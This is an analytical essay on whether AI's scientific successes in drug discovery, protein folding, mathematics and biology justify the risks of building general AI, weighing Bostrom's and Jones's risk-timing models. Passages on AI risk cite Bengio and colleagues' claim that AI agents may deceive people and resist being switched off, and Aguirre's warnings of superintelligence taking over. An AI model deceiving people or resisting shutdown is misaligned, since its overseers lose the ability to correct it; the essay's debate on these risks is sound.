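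Rentosertib matters here because AI was used to choose its target as well as its molecule. Xu says nobody had linked the target, TNIK, to fibrosis before. If the Phase 3 trial succeeds, Koller's objection would be somewhat weaker, though one good target would not show that AI can find good targets reliably.

Safety is another problem. Alex Devereson, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that unintended effects elsewhere in the body cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages. Current AI models struggle to predict these effects, according to Rawat in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. Narasimhan says scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, ynet's *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות* reports. The figure can't be precise, but he uses it to explain why AI has learned to write code faster than it has learned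 biology.

Established drugmakers have an interest in this argument, since they would rather be indispensable than be replaced by AI. But their spending shows that they take AI seriously. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, called the claim that AI will cure cancer "maybe a little bit of a jump", but his company has agreed to pay Insitro $40 million up front and up to $1.46 billion later for help finding drugs.

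Narasimhan is harder to dismiss as self-interested. He is on Anthropic's board and his company is a partner of Isomorphic, so he would gain if investors believed the larger promises. The cardiologist Eric Topol considers himself a Hassabis "superfan", according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. But like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he argues that current models don't understand cause and effect in biology well enough to produce breakthrough cures reliably.

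### The AI leaders' reply

In a speech marking Anthropic's stock market listing in November, Amodei said that progress against disease is too slow and repeated his forecast of a century's progress in a decade, according to ynet.

Much of the drugmakers' evidence does not test Amodei's forecast. Vertex tried the AI tools that existed at the time, while Amodei is predicting what a far more capable system would do, including running experiments to find out which targets matter. The failures of 50 AI companies therefore cannot refute his forecast. For the same reason, the successes of today's tools, such as zasocitinib and AlphaFold, do little to support it.

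Amodei's other reply is his 2024 argument that much better drugs would need shorter trials. Narasimhan partly agrees. He thinks development could speed up dramatically if regulators became convinced that companies can predict how a drug will behave in the body. But he doesn't expect this soon, and says drugs will still need testing in animals and then in people. They mainly disagree about how quickly predictions will become good enough to replace some of the testing.

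### How much time could faster discovery save?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the trials. Narasimhan puts the discovery stage at an average of four years and says that AI already shortens it by up to two. Suppose a drug takes 10 to 12 years in all, that discovery takes four of them, and that work starts in January 2027:

| Discovery stage | Total time | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, as now | 10 to 12 years | 2037 to 2039 |
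| Two years | 8 to 10 years | 2035 to 2037 |
| No time at all | 6 to 8 years | 2033 to 2035 |

Halving the discovery stage would cut total development time by about a fifth, and even instant discovery would cut it by no more than 40%. Narasimhan's forecast of eight years therefore requires saving time in other stages, unless discovery becomes instant. AI might save some of that time by helping companies find suitable patients for trials. AstraZeneca has signed a deal with the software company Oracle to simplify its search for trial patients.

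The table also assumes that the first attempt works. At the usual success rate of 8%, a company would need about 28 independent attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one approval. If the rate rose to 12%, as Narasimhan hopes, it would need about 18. AI could make it much cheaper to design that many drugs and test them side by side. However, attempts that all aim at the same target are not independent, and if the target is wrong, all 28 will probably fail.

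The calculation makes Amodei's November promise easier to check before 2036. At the fastest usual pace, a drug takes about six years to get from its first human test to approval. To make Alzheimer's or heart disease a relic by November 2036, treatments would have to enter human trials by about the end of 2030, or earlier if millions of patients are to receive them in time. If trial registries list no such treatments by then, the promise could come true only if trials had become much faster.

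## Do narrow scientific successes show that general AI would bring similar benefits?

AI has not cured a disease yet, but medicine moves slowly, and a patient supporter of the science case can fairly say that it is too early to judge. Until the cures arrive or fail to arrive, people have to rely on an inference: AlphaFold was a triumph, so general AI should bring many more. The inference joins three claims:

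- AI can solve hard scientific problems.
- General AI can solve them.
- The solutions will reach people and do them more good than harm.

AlphaFold is near-proof that AI can solve hard scientific problems, but much weaker evidence that general AI would bring similar benefits. Critics point out that AlphaFold is a different kind of system, built by a specialist team for one job. Defenders reply that AlphaFold and chatbots are both deep neural networks and that both use attention, a technique for working out which parts of the input matter to one another. Both sides have their facts right, but systems that share a method do not necessarily have the same abilities.

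AlphaFold is even weaker as evidence that people will benefit. Five years after its release, biologists have turned towards neglected proteins, but early drug research has not visibly done the same.

People can easily move from a specific scientific result to a broader claim about AI's benefits without noticing. When OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its general model GPT-6 Astra had produced new mathematics, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) explained that this mattered because it could speed up discoveries in medicine. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system, though nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Amodei told the United Nations the same day that AI could bring "profound progress in the near future on diseases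 that have plagued humanity for millennia".

### Why protein folding suited AI

Protein folding easily met the conditions that Hassabis set out in his Nobel lecture, which were an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of success and plenty of data. Hill and Stein chose AlphaFold as a case study partly because the task it automates is "unusually well defined".

Hassabis's list should probably also include how quickly a guess can be checked. AlphaFold's training program could check each guess almost immediately, which is possible only when the right answers already exist.

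Alzheimer's disease has an enormous number of possible treatments to search but no quick, reliable way to judge them. A trial takes a year or more to show whether a drug preserves patients' memory and independence. Researchers can use a quicker measure, such as how much of the protein amyloid a drug clears from the brain, but it can mislead. Two approved antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, clear a great deal of amyloid but slow decline only modestly. An AI system that designed molecules to clear amyloid perfectly might still help patients very little.

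The data are also poor, because the disease starts years before anyone notices symptoms and doctors cannot easily take samples from a living brain. AlphaFold-like progress is plausible on parts of the problem, such as designing a molecule for a chosen target, but Hassabis's conditions give little reason to expect it on the problem as a whole.

Altman has also promised new fundamental physics. The field has a clear measure of success but, as Amodei accepts, too few measurements to choose between theories. For this reason, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast "data-rich biology" with "anomaly-sparse physics" in a book chapter also titled *AI in Science*.

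Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They think AI has helped most with design, the stage AlphaFold belongs to, and less with choosing questions. They also expect tasks that need judgment and have little data to stay hard for AI for about the next ten years. This is an assumption of their model, not a finding, and they allow that AI might eventually acquire such judgment.

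### How far should AlphaFold raise anyone's confidence?

According to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, evidence should raise confidence in a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

Suppose a woman in 2020, before AlphaFold 2, thinks there is a 30% chance that general AI will one day deliver major cures. She then asks how likely AlphaFold's success was in each case. If general AI will deliver cures, deep learning must be good at biology, so she puts AlphaFold's success at 90%. If general AI will not deliver, the likeliest reasons are slow trials, unknown drug targets and scarce data. None of these would have stopped a program from learning protein shapes from a full archive, so she puts it at 80%. Her new confidence is:

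(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%

AlphaFold has moved her by three percentage points. Other starting assumptions give different answers:

| View of AlphaFold's success | Chance of it if general AI will deliver cures | Chance of it if general AI will not | Confidence in cures rises from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely either way | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Surprising either way | 12% | 10% | 34% |
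| Likely only if AI will deliver cures | 90% | 30% | 56% |

The middle row deals with the objection that AlphaFold astonished people. It did, and Hill and Stein cite an account in which scientists who saw the first results described themselves as "in shock". But AlphaFold's success is evidence that cures will follow only if it would have been more surprising in a world where they never come.

The last row is the best case for AlphaFold as evidence. Someone who doubted AI cures in 2019 mainly because living things seemed too messy for deep learning should have become much less doubtful after AlphaFold. Few informed sceptics now doubt AI cures for that reason. The drugmakers who doubt Amodei's forecast talk about targets, trials and side effects, so the first row is closer to their case. Evidence also counts only once, so a person who raised her estimate when AlphaFold 2 came out has no reason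 to raise it again when the Nobel committee honours it or a chief executive mentions it.

### General models in mathematics

People who justify AGI development by its scientific benefits no longer have to rely on AlphaFold, because general models have begun to produce scientific results. Most of these are in mathematics, and they came after a claim that proved false. In 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing".

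A year later, that episode is a poor guide to what the models can do. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. An unreleased model had found the disproof during testing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed with ten more results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributes these to Astra and reports that some mathematicians objected strongly to how OpenAI had gone about the work.

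A much bigger claim came on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the result in its headline while noting the controversy around it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

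Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, covering 372 groups of related results. On 26 October it announced three more. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) describe how far the checking had got by October and November:

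| Claimed result | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth fluid flows can break down (Navier–Stokes) | 8 September | A computer has checked a formal proof, but it differs from the written one |
| 722 manuscripts on open problems | 6 October | Formal proofs for about 42% of main results; three manuscripts withdrawn, 14 revised |
| The Kakeya conjecture, on turning a needle in a small space, holds in every dimension | 26 October | Written and formal proofs published for experts to examine |
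| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast computers can solve certain problems, is false | 26 October | Proofs published; three computer scientists lead the review |
| Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it |

The formal proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. This is much stronger evidence than a company's word, but the computer checks the formal version, not the paper that people read. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the formal proof is a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

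The unformalised manuscripts are less certain to be correct. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

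Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant. The success rate would be about 18% if each of the 722 manuscripts answered a different problem, or about 9% if each of the 372 groups did. Neither figure is reliable without the failures, and OpenAI has not published its prompts.

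Even so, the release is good evidence that AI can do original mathematics. If the 42% applies evenly across the 372 groups, about 156 have formal proofs. If half of those turned out to be trivial or badly stated, dozens of new results would still remain. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, called the day of the release the start of "a new era", but Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

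It is less clear how general the model is. OpenAI describes it as an internal frontier model but has not released it or given its name, so outsiders can't tell how much special training it had in mathematics. Astra's ten results are a smaller achievement but clearer evidence on this point, since the public can use Astra for other things.

The model may have posed the problems itself, which would suggest unusual breadth. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspect it did. Some of the questions were very specific or ran against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, general models are already doing some of the work of choosing questions, which Agrawal and colleagues thought AI was weaker at.

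AI's successes in mathematics do not transfer easily to medicine, because mathematics suits AI even better than protein folding did. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it within hours, without a laboratory or patients. A model can therefore make thousands of failed attempts at little expense, whereas a thousand failed Phase 2 drug trials would involve tens of thousands of patients.

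Even the result closest to practical use can be a long way from it. Hundreds of papers, some in computational biology, use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that certain problems have no fast solution. If the hypothesis is false, those arguments need to be re-examined. But disproving it does not provide fast methods, and there may be none for the problems biologists care about.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, suggests another reason for OpenAI's interest. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), she says that most people find mathematics very hard, so research-level proofs make it easier to believe that AGI is near, which could help a company preparing to sell shares. Her point would hold even if every proof were correct, though she doesn't claim to know OpenAI's motive.

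### General models in biology

Biology is a fairer test of the promise of cures. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company set up a laboratory in spring 2026 to find out whether general AI models could speed up the kind of discoveries that led to gene editing.

Its first result involved reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples and asked for interesting new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in jumbo phages, very large viruses that infect bacteria. The discovery of CRISPR, now used for gene editing, also began with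 someone noticing strange repeats.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives a good argument for using a general model here. Ordinary search software looks for features its designers specified, so it misses oddities they did not think of. Human experts notice oddities but cannot read through billions of sequences. A model that can read the raw DNA and write its own software might be able to search that many sequences and still notice what is odd.

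Amodei wrote that the team suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Outside scientists were more cautious. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic itself describes the system's function as "still unknown".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published, but they had used Claude regularly for the last three of those years and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and a paper. He is concerned that later models were trained on this material. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco,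 confirmed that many people in the field knew of Mestre's work.

If Mestre's group simply made the discovery first, Anthropic loses its claim to a new discovery, but a general model that repeated years of specialist work in under a day would still be impressive. If Mestre's drafts reached the training data, the model may have drawn partly on them, and the result would be much weaker evidence. Yoon and colleagues report that the transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the repeats, which supports Anthropic. But Mestre says nobody can settle the matter without examining more closely what the agents did.

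Another possible route involves no private conversations. A company that Mestre had advised applied for a patent on these enzymes in 2023, and patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months. The enzymes may therefore have been public by 2025, whether or not the application mentioned the repeats.

Anthropic's next project went further by including laboratory tests. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures in the cells of animals and plants. Biologists discovered them in 1986, but their function is still unknown. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) describes how Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and found likely relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms) and viruses. Claude then helped choose 44 genes for testing. Fifteen of them gave usable protein, and seven of those formed vault-like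 structures visible under an electron microscope.

Seven out of 44 is a respectable result for a first attempt, but it is harder to say how much of it is due to the AI. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, told *Science* that he could not easily separate Claude's contribution from that of Anthropic's money. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) also quotes Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, who thinks the work relied on traditional experiments at least as much as on AI. Independent reviewers have not yet assessed the paper. Mestre has objected to this project too, saying he had been using Claude to write software for modelling similar structures, and Anthropic again denies any influence.

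Claude has also designed proteins that stick to chosen targets, which is closer to making a drug. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs from two of its models worked in a test on 15 targets. The success rate ranged from 90% on some targets to zero on others, and the models received very little human help after the first prompt. Most were standard targets that other groups had studied extensively, which makes the results easier to compare but the task less like finding something new.

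Anthropic is not alone. Yoon and colleagues cite several earlier projects in which teams of AI agents proposed drug candidates, gene-editing experiments and explanations of biological mechanisms that laboratory work then confirmed. Laboratory confirmation is better evidence about general models than AlphaFold's success, but it comes roughly at the start of a drug's long development.

### From a result to a benefit

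Agrawal and colleagues stay neutral on how much AI will speed up economic growth, but they describe a calculation by the economist Chad Jones that helps explain why a burst of discoveries might bring modest gains. In Jones's model, the slowest tasks hold back the others. If machines did all cognitive work infinitely fast, and that work made up a third of the economy, total output would rise by only 50%, to 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times its old level. Drug development is limited in a similar way, since even instant discovery would leave most of the timetable in place.

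Amodei argues that powerful AI would also speed up laboratory work and testing, and the vault project gives this some support. Anthropic says Claude helped cut the time for purifying vaults from three days to 90 minutes, and built a structural model in 34 hours instead of several weeks. But it is much harder to shorten the 18 months needed to see whether a patient's memory holds up than to redesign a procedure for purifying a protein.

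It is also unclear who would develop a discovery further. R&D World, a trade publication, noted that Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who co-wrote the enzyme paper, did not say what the company would do with any promising drug candidates its programme found. A drugmaker would start clinical trials at that point.

The woman who began with 30% confidence in cures might have given general AI a 60% chance of being able to do original science and, if it could, a 50% chance of that science leading to cures (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). If the results of 2026 raise the 60% to 95%, her total rises to about 48%. That increase is much larger than the three points she gained from AlphaFold, so defenders are right to prefer the newer evidence.

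But however many theorems the models prove, her total can't pass 50% until she changes her mind about whether discoveries turn into cures. For that, a general model would have to identify a drug target that biologists had overlooked, and patients would then have to improve in a Phase 2 trial. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced such a result in the autumn of 2026.

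## Do these successes justify the risks of building general AI?

Suppose general AI does turn out to be able to find cures. Building it could still be a mistake if safer systems would have found most of them, because the people who promise the cures also say that general AI could be disastrous. Critics of AI companies use this to turn AlphaFold against the science case. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

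1. The most celebrated scientific gains came from narrow AI.
2. Narrow AI carries fewer of the dangers that people fear from general AI.
3. Public goodwill towards AI in science comes from those gains.
4. Companies draw on that goodwill to win acceptance for general AI.

If all four claims are true, people are accepting the risks of general AI in return for benefits they could have had without it. The "license to operate" that Amodei described to investors would come from the successes of narrow AI but be used to develop general AI.

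The claim that the gains came from narrow AI was almost indisputable when work on AlphaFold won a Nobel Prize in 2024. It is weaker now that general models have proved theorems and identified an unusual enzyme system, though no discovery by a general model has yet mattered as much to biology as AlphaFold has. The claim about goodwill needs to be tested with polls.

### Critics who doubt AGI and critics who fear it

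Few critics make the whole argument, and some concentrate on how companies talk. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It objects that people excuse the downsides of AI today because a future system will supposedly make up for them. People who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how the fixes would work, but nobody seems to have to explain how AGI would solve anything.

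*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes the term "AGI" as a convenient way for technology leaders to avoid accountability while they collect billions in investment and public money. Hanna and Bender say promises about AGI helped motivate the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in a funding bill. Both texts give good examples of people using promised solutions to deflect objections, but mostly about climate change, investment and regulation. Neither shows that AlphaFold's popularity has made anyone more willing to accept AGI.

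Other critics object to AGI as a goal. In a column carried by the Taipei Times in March 2025, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg saw no evidence that a company claiming to have built AGI would know how to cure cancer. She would rather companies aimed at something measurable, such as cutting errors in medical diagnosis by 30%. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues, gives a more general reason for this preference. They use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A company that says AGI will cure disease does not have to say which disease, how, or who will get the treatment. DeepMind had to make these kinds of decisions about AlphaFold before it started, and could have failed in public.

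The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, take AGI seriously and fear it. Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should prevent companies from building AGI and superintelligence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that AI agents may pursue goals nobody gave them, deceive people and resist being switched off, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably prevent this.

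These critics cannot all be right about AGI. If it is a myth, no one will lose control of it, and the complaint is about money and accountability. If it is possible and dangerous, AI Now is wrong to suggest that warnings about it are just another form of marketing. But critics on either side could object to companies using AlphaFold to advertise AGI.

### What tool AI keeps and gives up

Aguirre's alternative is tool AI, meaning AI that people keep specialised or under their direct control. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he says he thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and very high ability. In his view, a system with one of these properties, such as the Go program AlphaGo, is usually manageable, a system with two needs much more care, and nobody should build one with all three. His tool AI therefore includes much more than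 AlphaFold. It could include a general system of roughly human ability, or a very capable one that answers questions but does not act.

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be general but lack agency, meaning it would not pursue goals by acting on the world. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A biologist could ask how likely it is that blocking a certain protein would slow Alzheimer's disease, read the reasons, and then ask which experiment would best tell the competing theories apart. People would decide whether to run the experiment. In 2025 this was a research plan, not a working system, and it included a section on how to stop agency from emerging by accident.

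In the later stages of drug development, such tools would probably deliver nearly the same medical gains as general AI. Narasimhan of Novartis says AI can already halve the discovery stage. If he is right, even a general AI that made discovery instant would save only about two more years on a drug of this kind, unless it also sped up the trials.

The harder cases are diseases for which nobody knows the right target. Here defenders of general AI can point to Anthropic's enzyme search, in which Claude found the repeats without instructions to look for them. Narrow tools can also use algorithms that companies develop for AGI, as Hassabis says.

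Aguirre could answer that the enzyme search was already close to tool AI, since people chose the question and decided which results to pursue. But the agents did the searching on their own, so keeping people "deeply and centrally involved", as he wants, would presumably have slowed the search. If we built nothing more general than AlphaFold, we would probably miss many discoveries. We would miss fewer with tool AI in Aguirre's wider sense, but it would also be riskier.

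He admits this. He expects tools at today's level to be "probably" manageable, and lists ways they could do harm, including helping criminals make chemical weapons, impersonating people, and displacing workers. Narrow systems can be dangerous too, particularly in biology. It is still reasonable to claim that they carry fewer of the feared risks, because a protein predictor cannot form a plan to avoid being switched off.

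Aguirre also concedes that cures would take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worthwhile because people can build AGI later, once they know how to do so safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is true for a delay of a year or two but not for one of twenty years, during which more than a billion people would die at the current rate.

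### Hassabis's slower path

The most useful support for tool AI comes from Hassabis, even though he wants to build AGI. He told the Guardian in 2025 that, if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". Cleo Abram read the remark back to him in April 2026, in Huge Conversations' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*.

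He stood by it. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have built AGI together in an effort like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, making sure they understood each step. This might have taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, people could have benefited from many narrow AI systems like AlphaFold, which might have brought cures for cancer or new sources of energy.

This is a considerable concession from Hassabis, one of the main proponents of the science case. If narrow AI could have produced cures during a slow approach to AGI, the hope of cures is a weak reason to build AGI quickly. But he did not say that narrow AI could do everything, and his slow path still ended in AGI.

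He also argued that the faster path has been better in some ways. Progress is quicker, which helps the good uses as well as the bad. The public can use systems only three to six months behind the best in the laboratories, so society gets used to AI gradually. Millions of users also find faults that a company's own testers would miss. These are real advantages, but the last two are arguments for releasing general AI early once a company has decided to build it, and have little to do with curing disease.

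He attributed what actually happened to competition. He said language had turned out to be easier for AI than he expected, ChatGPT became a success, and everyone is now locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", in addition to the rivalry between the United States and China. In June, he warned of a race to the bottom and called for regulation (Stanford GSB, 2026).

### Would rivals build it anyway?

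Many people in the industry would say that if one company stops building AGI, another will build it with less care. This may well be true, and it can justify a careful company in continuing. But the argument would be just as strong if AGI were certain never to cure anything, because it depends only on what competitors would do. A company that relies on it cannot also claim that the public has accepted AGI because of its benefits, since the argument applies whatever the public thinks.

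The argument also depends on nobody being able to slow all the competitors at once. A single company can't, but governments might be able to, which is presumably why Hassabis wants regulation. Aguirre sees no winner worth supporting in the race between the United States and China, which he describes as a race to decide which country superintelligence takes over first. His conclusion follows if nobody can control superintelligence, but it will not persuade an official who thinks her own country could.

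### How much risk could cures justify?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, recently made the most careful version of the argument from delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

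In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or cure ageing, so that everyone had the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the chance of disaster is x, building it now rather than never raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

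which is true whenever x is below about 97%. More generally, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (q<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub>m<sub>0</sub>), where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> measure how good a year of life is.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk of extinction. The model leaves out a great deal, and he later adds some of it, including a discount rate, which counts each future year of life as worth slightly less than the one before. The table applies the formula to several outcomes, first without a discount and then with the 3% rate Bostrom uses in many of his later models. It assumes that life afterwards is longer but no better.

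| Average years left with superintelligence | Average years left without it | Highest acceptable risk, no discount | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (ageing cured) | 40 | 97% | 44% |
| 117 (people live to 150, as Amodei forecasts) | 40 | 66% | 30% |
| 60 | 40 | 33% | 15% |
| 60 | 50, thanks to narrow AI | 17% | 7% |

The 97% acceptable risk depends almost entirely on curing ageing. Discounting cuts it by more than half, because most of the extra years are centuries away. If superintelligence added 20 years of life, and narrow AI would have added half of those anyway, the acceptable risk would fall to 7%.

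That is still high by the standards of any other technology, but it is within the range that some experts expect. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10%. At 10%, the gamble would be worth taking in seven of the eight cases in the table. The exception is the last case, where narrow AI has already delivered much of the benefit and future years count for less.

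People may also be more cautious than a calculation based on average outcomes assumes. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. He therefore adds mild risk aversion, which makes waiting longer more attractive.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Chad Jones asked a similar question about money. In his 2024 model, which Bostrom summarises, AI makes the economy grow faster but brings a constant chance of extinction each year, and a planner who wants the greatest total welfare decides how long to run it. In a simple version, the planner should stop when

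v = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until the gamble is no longer worth taking.

Suppose, for illustration, that growth is 10% a year, the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, and the value of life starts at six years' consumption. The planner stops when that value reaches ten years' consumption. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, this takes 40 years, with a 33% total chance of extinction by then. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, it takes four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If each is worth a quarter as much, it takes about two and a half years.

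A modest disagreement about how much rich people gain from getting richer changes the acceptable risk about eightfold. Bostrom reports that the risk Jones's planner will accept rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. This supports the science case, because it suggests that longer life is a much better reason to take risks with AI than higher incomes are.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a much more cautious conclusion. In one of its models, the planner would give up a substantial share of everyone's consumption to remove a risk of extinction that remains tiny even in the long run. The planner gives up the most when growth is fast and the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present.

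In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people alive now, not those of future generations. When he posted the paper online, he asked readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said that a full judgment would have to include other important factors. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, however, introduced the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* with the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading may be meant as a summary of Bostrom, but it omits most of his conditions.

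The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the whole approach, though at 58 he is among the people whose chances Bostrom is trying to improve. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom favours "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides about her own operation, whereas a few companies would be deciding for everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than would be best for humanity. Even if the arithmetic is right, an average benefit does not give anyone permission to take the risk.

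### What does a year's delay cost?

The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is artificial, since most people who want to slow down want to build it later. A year's delay costs at most a year's deaths, which is 62 million at 170,000 a day. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 82 million expected deaths. The table compares the two, adding one doubt at a time:

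| What powerful AI would do | Expected lives lost by a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly end all deaths | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| Certainly end half of them | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| Have a 50% chance of ending half of them | 16 million | 0.19 points |
| The same, but narrow AI would have prevented half of those deaths anyway | 8 million | 0.09 points |

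Slow clinical trials don't reduce these numbers, because a late start delays every later cure by the same amount. Unless the cures also reversed ageing, counting years of life instead of deaths might reduce them, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would kill children too.

Even the eight million lives in the last row would be a serious loss, and anyone who proposes a delay ought to say what it would achieve. But they would need to show only that a year of extra safety work could lower the risk of extinction by about one in a thousand.

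Bostrom's own models make waiting look deadlier. They assume that one person in 40 dies each year, which matches an average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day is about one person in 130 a year. This constant rate is a reasonable simplification over several decades, because today's young people will grow old, but over a delay of a year or two it overstates deaths more than threefold.

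Bostrom still finds that some delay is often best, and under most starting assumptions the best delay is a few months or a few years. The longest delays come when safety research is progressing at a moderate pace, because the risk soon falls far enough to launch if research is going very well, and waiting achieves little if it is going very badly. Since he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the real system, he would often move quickly to AGI and then pause before using it fully. This requires a developer who can stop at that point with rivals close behind, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

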